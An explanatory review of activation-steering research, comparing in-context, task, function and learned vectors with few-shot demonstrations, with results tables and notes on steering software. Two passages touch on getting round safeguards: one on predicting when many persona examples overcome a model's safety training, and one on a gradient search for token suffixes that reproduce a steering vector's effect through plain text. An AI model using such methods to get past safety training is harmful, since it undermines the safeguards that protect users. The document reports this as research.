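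This is weaker evidence against in-context vectors than it seems. Im and Li describe centred PCA, which is undefined when all the differences are equal. Their principal components also had length 1 and a maximum multiplier of 3, while the mean differences kept their original length, so the gap may partly reflect weaker steering by the principal components. Their proof concerns distances between hidden states, not the quality of the steered text.

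### Five rude sentences

Suppose a user wants a model to rewrite rude messages politely, and writes five pairs of rude and polite messages. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine each hidden state has three numbers, which reflect the text's tone, length, and particular words. The differences below are invented.

| Rude input | Polite output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Shut the door, idiot." | "Could you close the door, please?" | (3, 1, 2) |
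| "This report is garbage." | "I think this report still needs some work." | (3, 1, −2) |
| "Quit wasting my time." | "I'm afraid I only have a few minutes." | (3, 1, 1) |
| "Where's my food, you clown?" | "Could you tell me when my food will be ready?" | (3, 1, −1) |
| "Nobody asked you." | "Thank you, but I'd like to hear from the others first." | (3, 1, 0) |

Without centring, the first principal direction is about (0.95, 0.32, 0). It keeps the change in tone, which is the same in every pair, and drops the changes in wording, which are smaller and point in opposite directions, so the vector contains nothing about doors or reports. It also keeps the change in length, because every polite sentence is longer than the rude one. A user who wants polite messages that aren't longer needs some pairs in which the polite version is shorter. With centring, the first principal direction would be (0,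 0, 1), which represents only wording.

Now the user enters "Give me my money back, you crooks", and the last token has the state (1, 2, 4). With c = 2, the steered state is about (2.9, 2.6, 4). The third number, which represents the topic of money, still comes from the user's prompt because steering hasn't changed it. A real model doesn't separate information so neatly, and later layers can mix it.

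Brumley and colleagues note that the original experiments also added the word "Paraphrase:" after the input, so the prompt specified the task and the vector only had to supply the style. They left the word out to see what the vector could do alone. In one of their examples, the input was a complaint about a car rental company with "clueless staff" and higher prices than online. The steered Llama 2 Chat wrote, "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" The output kept the complaint's subject and took on the vector's positive tone, but it lost the complaint's meaning.

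The test closest to the rude messages was detoxification, which used pairs in which GPT-4 had rewritten toxic sentences respectfully. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the vector raised the share of outputs that a classifier judged safe from 67% to 96%. That figure excludes highly repetitive outputs, and the remaining text was still more repetitive than normal. Results also depended heavily on the format of the demonstrations.

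### Scaling the depth of reasoning

In *Fractional Reasoning*, Liu and colleagues use the same calculation to control how much a model reasons before it answers. Each pair contains the same question with two instructions, "Solve the mathematics problem with step-by-step detailed reasoning" and "Solve the mathematics problem with direct answering". Only the question changes from pair to pair, so the direction should mostly reflect the instructions. A positive strength lengthens the reasoning, and a negative one shortens it.

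They also rescale each steered state to its old length:

h′ = (h + c·v) × |h| / |h + c·v|

In the politeness example, the state (1, 2, 4) has length 4.6 and the steered state (2.9, 2.6, 4) has length 5.6. Rescaling multiplies the steered state by 0.82, which gives about (2.4, 2.1, 3.3). The later layers then receive a state of the usual size, but rescaling also weakens the information that was already there, reducing the third number from 4 to 3.3.

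In one test question, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts for 20 minutes and she has to begin again. The correct total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Without steering, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 120 minutes. At c = 0.12, it worked through the problem at greater length and got 160. At c = −0.12, it answered 120 minutes again, in a single sentence.

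Liu and colleagues don't have a way to find the best strength for each question. Instead, they generate answers at 20 strengths between −0.15 and 0.15 and pick one, either by majority vote or with a separate model that scores the answers (best-of-N). The baseline picks from the same number of answers to an ordinary prompt. These are the average accuracies over two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM8K, and a science benchmark, GPQA:

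| Model | Selection | Ordinary prompt | Varied strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Majority vote | 52.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best-of-N | 50.1% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Majority vote | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Best-of-N | 67.6% | 72.5% |

The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that already had training in reasoning, whose majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 87.1% to 92.7%.

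These gains are fairly consistent, but it's unclear how much of them comes from steering itself. Varying the strength makes the answers more diverse, and diversity alone can improve a vote or give a scoring model better candidates. A more informative baseline would mix answers to several prompts that ask for different amounts of reasoning.

For a second experiment, in which the model reviews an earlier solution, Liu and colleagues drop the principal direction. They blend the states from a prompt that asks for reflection with the states from one that doesn't:

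h′ = (h + c·h_reflect) / (1 + c)

At c = 1, this is an equal mix of the two. On a question about Post-it notes whose correct answer was 163, Llama 3.1 gave 94 at c = 0, 163 at c = 0.5 and 243 at c = 1. When Liu and colleagues took a majority vote over three strengths, average accuracy was 60.6% for Qwen, compared with 58.0% for the ordinary reflection prompt, and 48.1% for Llama, compared with 45.9%.

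### Vectors for models that take images

A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors along with the text. These models often describe objects that aren't in the picture. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this with two sets of vectors, both made from the same 50 examples.

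For the language model, each example has a picture, a correct caption, and a copy of the caption to which a GPT model has added errors. Liu and colleagues subtract the last token's state for the false caption from its state for the correct one, then use PCA to remove what is specific to each example. They add the resulting vectors at every layer.

The vectors for the image encoder are made differently. Liu and colleagues had found that models hallucinate less when given the average of the encoder's outputs for many noisy copies of a picture, but averaging loses detail and requires running the encoder many times. So they hide random patches of each picture, average the hidden states over 50 such copies, and subtract the states for the intact picture. The principal direction of these differences is meant to reproduce the benefit of averaging without the extra runs.

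On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, the accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 79.8% to 86.5%. Qwen-VL, which started from 83.5%, reached 85.2%. In longer captions by LLaVA-1.5, hallucinations became less common:

| Vectors | Captions with a hallucinated object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 75.2% |
| Image encoder only | 43.2% | 78.6% |
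| Language model only | 41.0% | 78.3% |
| Both | 35.8% | 76.8% |

The model didn't achieve this by mentioning fewer real objects, although its captions became about 8% shorter. Every test used the same vectors, with strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 for the captions and 0.9 for both sets elsewhere. These tests don't measure general reasoning, and *Revis* (2026) reports that the method makes models worse at it on the MM-Vet benchmark. The basic method is still in use. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) also takes the principal direction of hidden-state differences at each layer, but it learns how to disturb the image instead of hiding random patches.

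In-context vectors did much worse at answering open questions about pictures. In *LIVE*, Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested them on the 9-billion-parameter model IDEFICS, taking each difference between a question alone and the same question with its answer. On the benchmark VQAv2, accuracy was 29.3% without demonstrations, 34.8% with the in-context vector and 56.2% with 32 demonstrations in the prompt. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the vector raised accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points from 30.5%.

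The steered model also gave about 2,600 meaningless answers, such as a bare line break, to 10,000 VQAv2 questions, compared with about 260 without steering. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the task, in which one question requires counting and the next requires recognising an object, though too high a steering strength could also cause it. The answers "two", "yes" and "red" have little in common that a single direction could capture, unlike polite rewrites, which share a change in tone.

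The in-context vector didn't imitate in-context learning on VQAv2 or OK-VQA. The cosine similarity between the shift it caused in the model's states and the shift caused by 32 demonstrations was 0.03 on VQAv2 and −0.19 on OK-VQA, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Peng and colleagues' alternative, LIVE, still adds a vector at every layer but learns the vectors by gradient descent. It trains one vector and one strength per layer to make the model's output match both the correct answers and the output it gives with 32 random demonstrations. After training on 8,000 question-answer pairs, LIVE reached 58.5% on VQAv2 and 50.1% on OK-VQA, slightly higher than the model scored with the 32 demonstrations. The cosine similarities rose to 0.74 and 0.83.

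Even a well-trained vector leaves something out. An attention head's output is a weighted average over the tokens it reads. If a share μ of the weight falls on the demonstrations and the rest on the query, then

output = (1 − μ)·a_query + μ·a_demo = a_query + μ·(a_demo − a_query)

where a_query and a_demo are the averages over the query's tokens and the demonstrations' tokens. The last term is the shift that the demonstrations cause, and it explains why adding a vector can imitate them. But μ, a_demo and a_query all change from one query token to the next, while a fixed vector gives every token the same shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiFICL*, therefore train artificial entries that attention heads read as if they were demonstration tokens, so the shift can vary with the query.

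Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, add that demonstrations also change which of the query's own tokens an attention head attends to and what information it takes from them. Their method trains separate corrections for these effects. They tested it on Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model, against earlier methods including MimIC, which learns a shift for each attention head and adjusts the shift's strength to the query.

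| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 55.4% | 43.1% |
| 8 demonstrations in the prompt | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| LIVE | 67.6% | 54.9% |
| MimIC | 69.3% | 58.7% |
| HiFICL | 72.1% | 59.6% |
| ICL-R | 73.4% | 62.5% |

Accuracy rises as the shift becomes more flexible, which fits the argument that a fixed vector is too simple. However, HiFICL also trains 17 times as many parameters as LIVE on this model, which may explain part of the gain. More demonstrations also don't always provide a better target to imitate. When Li and colleagues put 32 in Idefics2's prompt, its accuracy on VQAv2 was 50.6%, lower than with none.

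## Can one vector replace the demonstrations it came from?

Task vectors and function vectors, unlike the in-context vector, come from prompts in which the model is learning from demonstrations. Researchers can therefore use them to test the stronger claim that a model compresses its demonstrations into one vector and answers the query from that vector alone.

Hendel and colleagues write the claim as an equation. If S is the set of demonstrations, x the query and T the model, then

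T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

The early layers, A, turn the demonstrations into a vector θ. The remaining layers, f, apply θ to the query without using the demonstrations again. This description could easily be false, because every layer of a transformer can read the whole prompt, so the model could instead compare the query with each demonstration in every layer.

### Replacing a hidden state

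To test the claim, Hendel and colleagues separated A from f:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Record the hidden state of the last arrow after L layers. This is the task vector θ.
3. Run the model on "Corn →", with no demonstrations.
4. At layer L, replace the arrow's hidden state with θ and let the remaining layers finish.

If θ contains the task, the model should answer "Yellow". "Plum" is a dummy query. If "Corn" were used in its place, the early layers could use the demonstrations to compute corn's colour, and θ would then contain the answer as well as the task.

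"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" tested replacing demonstrations with a vector on 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a French word, forming a plural and naming a country's capital. It used seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, and chose the layer L for each model on separate data. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the demonstrations in the prompt. With neither, they reached only 10 to 20%.

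In a second experiment, the prompt demonstrated one task while the vector came from another:

| Task in the prompt | Task in the vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 96% | 95% |

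The demonstrations were still in the prompt, so the layers above L could have recovered the original task from them. They mostly didn't, which is good evidence that the model has identified the task by layer L.

The vectors were also fairly stable. Hendel and colleagues used LLaMA 7B to make 50 vectors for each task, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task clustered together. When they converted LLaMA 13B's vector for French-to-English translation into vocabulary words, the top ten included "English", which never appeared in the prompt.

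These tasks are a favourable test, though, because the models had already learned capitals and plurals in training. The vector only had to indicate which familiar task to perform, rather than store a new rule. Hendel and colleagues note that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector, and that they didn't test longer answers.

### Building a vector from attention heads

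Todd and colleagues first averaged GPT-J's hidden states at the last token over many prompts that demonstrated antonyms, then added the average at layer 12 to prompts without demonstrations. The model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. A hidden state contains much besides information about the task, so they looked for the attention heads that carry that information.

To find them, they shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced the output of one head, a, with its average output ā on correct prompts for the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer y rose. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

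CIE(a) = P(y | shuffled prompt, with a set to ā) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

If the probability of "cold" rises from 5% to 20%, for example, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest averages: 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, and 100 of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The function vector for a task t is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

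vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the selected heads

They added this vector about a third of the way up each model, at the last token of a prompt that contained only the query. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

| Model | No vector | Averaged hidden state | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | not reported | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | not reported | 83.8% |

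The percentages count only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its in-context ability the vector preserves. Accuracy over all queries could be lower, but Todd and colleagues report similar results when they include the other queries. On 34 further tasks, the function vector reached 46.1% with GPT-J and 74.2% with Llama 2.

Two-step tasks were harder. In one set, GPT-J had to pick the last word of a list and then transform it. For these tasks, Todd and colleagues counted every query. The model put the last verb into the past tense 89% of the time with ten demonstrations and 18% with the function vector. For plurals, accuracy fell from 90% to 28%.

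Arithmetic on the vectors sometimes helped. Adding the vectors for "copy the last item" and "name the capital of the first item", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", should give a vector for "name the capital of the last item". This combined vector was 60% accurate, compared with 15% for the function vector taken directly from the task and 32% for ten demonstrations. The same method was only 6% accurate at translating the last word into French.

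A function vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced the antonym vector with a new one built to match its 100 most probable vocabulary words, accuracy dropped from 48.2% to 4.8%. The original vectors also work on prompts formatted differently from the demonstrations. With the English–French vector added, GPT-J continued "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

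Disturbing the model at random does not produce the same effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) covers two abstract rules in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In ABA the third item repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. Function vectors raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB, while random vectors of the same length lowered it to 0.5%. Switching off nine heads that read out the answer cut accuracy with the function vectors to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB, so the model still needs its own components to apply the rule that the vector supplies.

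### How the demonstrations combine

A function vector made from several demonstrations is close to a weighted sum of vectors made from each one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this with Gemma 2 2B in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. For each demonstration, they prevented the final token from reading the others and recorded the resulting function vector. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum of these vectors. The cosine similarity between the fitted and real vectors averaged at least 0.925, and the fitted vectors preserved most of the effect on the model's answers.

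Each demonstration's weight depends on the others. "B → B" could show either copying or capitalising, while "b → B" rules out copying. When Wang and colleagues mixed ambiguous demonstrations with clear ones, the heads that form the function vector attended more to the clear ones. This effect was stronger when the demonstrations could also attend to each other. So although the last step is close to a simple sum, the model first identifies which demonstrations are informative. Most steering methods skip this step because they average vectors from separate examples.

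### Which mappings can a single vector express?

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends the original ones. They derive this for a simplified transformer with linear attention. Given one demonstration, such a model predicts the output for an input x as Wx, where W is a rank-one matrix, meaning that W = abᵀ for two vectors a and b.

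A matrix of this kind can't swap two different things. For any input x,

Wx = a(b · x)

which is always a multiple of a. Suppose W has to turn x into y and y back into x. Both must then be multiples of a, so y = λx for some number λ. Applying W twice multiplies x by λ² and must return x, so λ is 1 or −1. The only possible two-way mappings are therefore copying (y = x) and negation (y = −x).

To see whether real models have the same limit, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. A prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the correct answer is "d". They used LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations:

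| Task | Demonstrations, one way | Vector, one way | Demonstrations, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

In the letter task, the vector usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The exceptions were copying, at 98%, and antonyms, at 73%. Dong and colleagues match these to y = x and y = −x.

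The pattern fits the prediction, but taken literally, the theory also rules out a task the vector can do. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals either, yet the task vector does this with 91% accuracy. A real model must get the individual letter pairs from its weights, with the vector selecting the mapping. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that one extracted vector can select a single mapping but has trouble selecting one that depends on the kind of input.

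An extracted vector can also outperform one real demonstration. With LLaMA 13B, a vector taken from ten demonstrations scored 74% on translation, compared with 58% for a prompt with one demonstration. On knowledge questions, the two were about equal. Adding a single vector to a four-demonstration prompt raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 67% to 70%, and inserting a different vector at every arrow raised it slightly more, to 73%.

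### The right shift depends on the query

If one vector could fully replace the demonstrations, they would have to shift the model's hidden state in the same way for every query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured this shift directly. For a query x, they subtracted the final-layer state without demonstrations from the state with them:

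Δ(x) = h_with(x) − h_without(x)

They then tried to predict Δ(x) in three ways and added the prediction to the state of a new query. One was the average shift, which is the same for all queries. Another was a matrix multiplied by the query's own state, W·h_without(x), and the last was a small neural network. The tests used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and eight text-classification benchmarks:

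| What the model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The query only | 63.5% |
| The average shift | 55.7% |
| A shift calculated by a matrix | 75.2% |
| A shift calculated by a small network | 77.7% |
| About 30 demonstrations in the prompt | 82.7% |

The model did worse with the average shift than with no shift at all, partly because the shift was added after the final layer. No computation remains there to combine the vector with the query, so a constant vector pushes the model toward the same answers whatever the text is. Vectors added at earlier layers did better in Kwon and colleagues' tests. Hendel and colleagues' task vector reached 70.8% and the function vector 66.8%, both still well below the accuracy with demonstrations.

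The method is training-free because a formula computes the matrix from the hidden states of 256 unlabelled queries, without gradient descent. For this model, the matrix has about 17 million entries, while a vector has 4,096. The matrix is a compact replacement for the demonstrations, but it is not a single vector. The method in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise generates a new vector for each query.

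The dummy query doesn't completely separate the task from the input either. According to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the vectors that models form on their own are often weak and mixed with information about the query. The paper's solution is to add a training objective that makes the model store the task separately, which is of little use to someone who wants to steer an existing model.

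It also matters which token the vector comes from. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports on a task in which the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model tracks a walk through a graph. The average shift that demonstrations caused at the steps of the walk was nearly perpendicular to the task vector, which came from the token just before the answer. Different tokens may need different shifts, in which case the vector from the end of the prompt doesn't capture everything the demonstrations changed.

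In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) found a more specific gap when they studied structural priming, the tendency to repeat a sentence structure. After the sentence "I gave a book to her", both people and language models become more likely to reuse that structure instead of the one in "I gave her a book". The researchers took vectors from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as it processed example sentences, then added them as it processed new ones. From layer 15 of 40 onwards, the vectors shifted the model's preference in the expected direction for all 22 verbs.

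With real examples in the prompt, however, a surprising sentence has a larger effect than an expected one. If a verb usually appears in the "gave her a book" form, seeing it in the other form changes the model's preference more. The vectors had the opposite pattern, in which verbs that already favoured a structure pushed the model further towards it. Editing the vectors showed that they contain information about how surprising each example was, and that this information can influence the output. But adding the vectors doesn't make the model use this information the way real examples do. Zhou and colleagues took their vectors only at the verb, so another position might give a different result.

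### Learned vectors

All these vectors come from hidden states that the model happens to produce. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, asked how well a single vector could do if it didn't have to come from there. They searched for θ by gradient descent, minimising

−log P(y | x, θ)

where y is the correct answer to a query x without demonstrations. They compared the results with extracted vectors on seven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B:

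| Where the vector is added | Task vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with 8 demonstrations in the prompt | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

Eight demonstrations alone gave slightly under 80%. So on these tasks, one vector at one token can beat the demonstrations, and extracted vectors do poorly because of how they are extracted. The gap is partly due to the choice of layer, since extracted vectors are sensitive to it and layer 16 is later than the layer Todd and colleagues used, which was a third of the way up.

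A learned vector, however, comes from a labelled training set and can contain information that eight demonstrations don't, so it isn't a compressed version of them. Some of its success may also come simply from specifying which words the model should answer with. Yang and colleagues took the vector for a true-or-false task about whether one sentence follows from another and applied it to other tasks. Accuracy was 46% on RTE, a similar task with the same two answers, and between 0% and 1.3% on the rest. Guessing between the two answers would give about 50% on RTE, so the vector probably transferred the choice of words and not the skill.

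Todd and colleagues inferred that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the later layers, but Yang and colleagues found that, on a sentiment task, a single matrix closely approximates what those layers do to a learned vector. The matrix mostly rotates the vector towards the answer words "positive" and "negative", and the attention heads produce most of this rotation. The two findings are compatible if the vector makes all the possible answers more likely and the model's processing of the query decides between them. That is easier to imagine for two sentiment labels than for antonyms, where almost every query has a different answer.

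*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a more recent method that adds two learned vectors before the first layer. One vector changes the final token and the words that introduce the answer, and the other changes the rest of the prompt. Trained on up to 256 labelled queries per task, the method beat both 15 demonstrations and earlier task vectors on the 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues had used.

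It also did well on questions about pictures, where methods with more flexible shifts had seemed to have the advantage. These are results for LLaVA-Interleave 7B on VQAv2:

| Method | Trained numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | none | 27.7% |
| 8 demonstrations in the prompt | none | 68.6% |
| LIVE | about 130,000 | 75.2% |
| HiFICL | 2.2 million | 75.4% |
| Two vectors | about 8,000 | 76.1% |

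Ding and colleagues attribute this to where the vectors are added. A vector added to the input passes through every layer and changes how the tokens attend to each other, so its final effect can vary by query even though the vector is fixed. This weakens the argument that a fixed vector is too simple to imitate demonstrations. A vector may be able to do much more than the extracted ones do, but finding such a vector takes labelled examples and gradient descent. This is a small amount of fine-tuning, which gives up the main attraction of in-context learning.

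### Vectors as priors, demonstrations as evidence

Instead of asking whether a vector can replace demonstrations, Bigelow and colleagues asked how the two combine. They start from Bayes' rule. Let c be a concept, such as a narcissistic persona, and c′ its absence. After reading a context x, the odds of c are

P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, or how strongly the model favours c before it reads anything. The second factor measures how much better c explains the context. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each source of influence adds its own term.

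Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior. If a direction in the hidden states represents the concept, adding m times the steering vector raises the log odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the context. Demonstrations supply the evidence. Each one should add the same amount, but earlier work had found that later examples count for less, so the evidence from N demonstrations grows as a power of N below 1. Altogether:

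log odds of c = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds without steering, a is the effect of the steering vector, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α determines how quickly additional examples lose value. Bigelow and colleagues estimate all four from the model's behaviour.

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N demonstrations contribute √N. These numbers are invented.

| Steering strength m | Probability of the persona's answer after 16 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to reach 50% |
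|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 64 |
| 0 | 12% | 36 |
| 1 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 4 |

The vector has the same effect as 20 demonstrations at m = 1 and 32 at m = 2. How much a given change in log odds changes the probability depends on how close the probability is to 50%, so behaviour can seem stable for a long time and then change abruptly.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilist, and convinced that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model had to answer yes or no to whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the persona. They computed the vectors using contrastive activation addition.

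As predicted, the probability of a matching answer followed an S-shaped curve as the number of demonstrations grew, and another as the steering strength grew. Positive steering moved the first curve to the left, so the model needed fewer demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the four numbers at some steering strengths and used them to predict the behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of demonstrations at which the persona's answer became the more likely one. Such predictions could help estimate when a long prompt full of bad examples will overcome a model's safety training.

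This is strong evidence that the two effects add in log odds, at least for averages over many questions. It's weaker evidence that steering changes a prior, because the equation would fit equally well if a·m were a fixed amount of extra evidence. The equation also fails when m is too large, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The theory doesn't explain why vectors made from prompts with several demonstrations, rescaled to the same length, steered less strongly than vectors made from single questions.

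Most of the experiments also involve only two answers. For a yes-or-no question, one number describes the balance between the persona and its absence, so a vector and a set of demonstrations can differ only in how far they move that number. A translation task has thousands of possible answers, and two interventions that make French equally likely can still lead to different French words. Bigelow and colleagues leave the extension to more than two concepts for future work.

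## What do the two methods need from the model and its user?

Anyone who can type into a chat window can put demonstrations in a prompt. Activation addition and the in-context vector need more than that:

| Requirement | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Read access to hidden states | Nobody can compute a vector for the model |
| Write access to hidden states | The vector can't affect the output |
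| Example texts | There are no activations to subtract |
| A search over strength and, for activation addition, the layer | The vector may do nothing or make the text incoherent |
| A way to score the results | The user has to choose the settings by eye |
| A model that already has the ability | The vector has nothing to draw out |

### Access to hidden states

The user reads the model's hidden states once, to compute the vector, and changes them every time the steered model runs. Someone who downloads a finished vector only needs to be able to change the hidden states, but the vector has to fit the model. A vector from GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries and can't be added to Llama 2 7B's hidden states, which have 4,096. Even if the sizes match, the vector may not work, because two models can represent the same concept in different directions.

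Companies that offer a model through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving text, usually allow neither kind of access. Turner and colleagues list this as a limitation of activation addition. Goedecke points out in a May 2026 blog post, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, that only OpenAI can find or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5. ChatGPT and Claude Code have no steering controls.

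The developers of closed models can steer them. Anthropic did so with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. But Goedecke thinks developers have little reason to steer their products, because they can train a model to behave as they want.

Anthropic has also let some outside testers steer Claude by strengthening concepts from a subset of its internal features, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*. This is more limited than either method here, both of which let users compute a vector from their own prompts or demonstrations but require access to the model's hidden states.

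Open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't have this restriction. Both methods only run the model forwards, so a computer that can generate text with a model can also make vectors for it. Turner and colleagues used a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

### Software for open-weight models

llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, has steering built in. Debian's manual page for it lists options for loading one or more "control vectors", another name for steering vectors, and for setting the strength of each. A companion tool makes the vectors from example prompts, using either principal component analysis or the mean. Its instructions, which Debian also distributes, recommend adding them above layer 10. DwarfStar 4, a version of llama.cpp that runs only the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also includes steering. When Goedecke described it, eight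 days after its release, it did little more than change how wordy the answers were.

Companies that serve many users usually run models on an inference engine, software that trades flexibility for speed. vLLM is one of the most popular engines. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *vLLM Hook v1* that the standard version doesn't let users read or change activations, and they offer a plug-in that does. The user lists the layers, strength and vector in a configuration file and can change them for each request.

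vLLM processes tokens from several users' requests in the same forward pass, so adding a vector to the whole batch would steer everyone's text. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens* (2026), looks up where each request's tokens begin and end, then adds the vector only to the tokens of the request it was meant for. vLLM also saves time by recording a sequence of operations on the graphics card and replaying it. The usual way to edit hidden states, a small function that runs after a layer, doesn't work during a replay, so Ko and colleagues build the addition into the recorded sequence.

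Steering this way adds little time. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports an example with Microsoft's Phi-3 mini that took about 2.7 seconds on vLLM both with and without steering. Steering in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use, took 25 seconds.

The largest models need further work because they must be split across many graphics cards. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two open-source libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, don't yet handle this. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes modifying another inference engine, SGLang, to reach the hidden states of a very large model. *vLLM-Lens* works on models of up to a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.5, which ran across four machines. The Kimi test read the hidden states to detect lies and didn't steer the model, so it doesn't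 show whether vectors work well at this size.

A few services steer open-weight models for people who don't want to run one themselves. Neuronpedia has a website and an API that accept custom vectors. Goodfire launched a commercial API called Ember in December 2024 for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ember's users adjust features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break hidden states into separate concepts. API Evangelist's *Goodfire* reports that the company is now merging this work into a broader platform, Silico.

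### Replacing the vector with text

If a piece of text could cause the same hidden states as a vector, people could use that text in a chat window without access to the model's internals. In the bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Batuhan Akar searched for such text. The vector to be matched makes a model answer English prompts in German. It is a difference in means between German and English versions of the same questions and answers.

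Chat models place a few fixed tokens between the user's prompt and the answer. The search uses these positions:

1. Add the vector to the hidden states of the fixed tokens at four layers, and record the resulting states as targets.
2. Remove the vector and put a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens after the user's prompt.
3. Measure how far the states at the same positions are from the targets.
4. Use gradients to find promising replacements for the tokens in the suffix, test 512 candidates that each change one token, and keep the best.
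5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds.

The distance that the search tries to reduce is

L(s) = Σ |a(x, s) − t|²

where x is the prompt, s the suffix, a(x, s) a hidden state that they produce, and t its target. The sum covers all the fixed tokens and all four layers.

With a separate suffix for each of 30 test prompts, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered 86.7% of them in German. With the vector added instead, it answered 90% in German, which is one more prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 96.7% in German with suffixes.

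Akar also looked for a single suffix that would work on any prompt. The suffixes found by searching over 20 prompts produced German answers to 73% of 30 new prompts in Gemma, 80% in Qwen3 and 97% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Gemma's suffix worked on only 5% of prompts in the larger 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In a variant of the method, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, and the resulting suffix worked on 97% of new prompts in the small Gemma and 100% in the large one.

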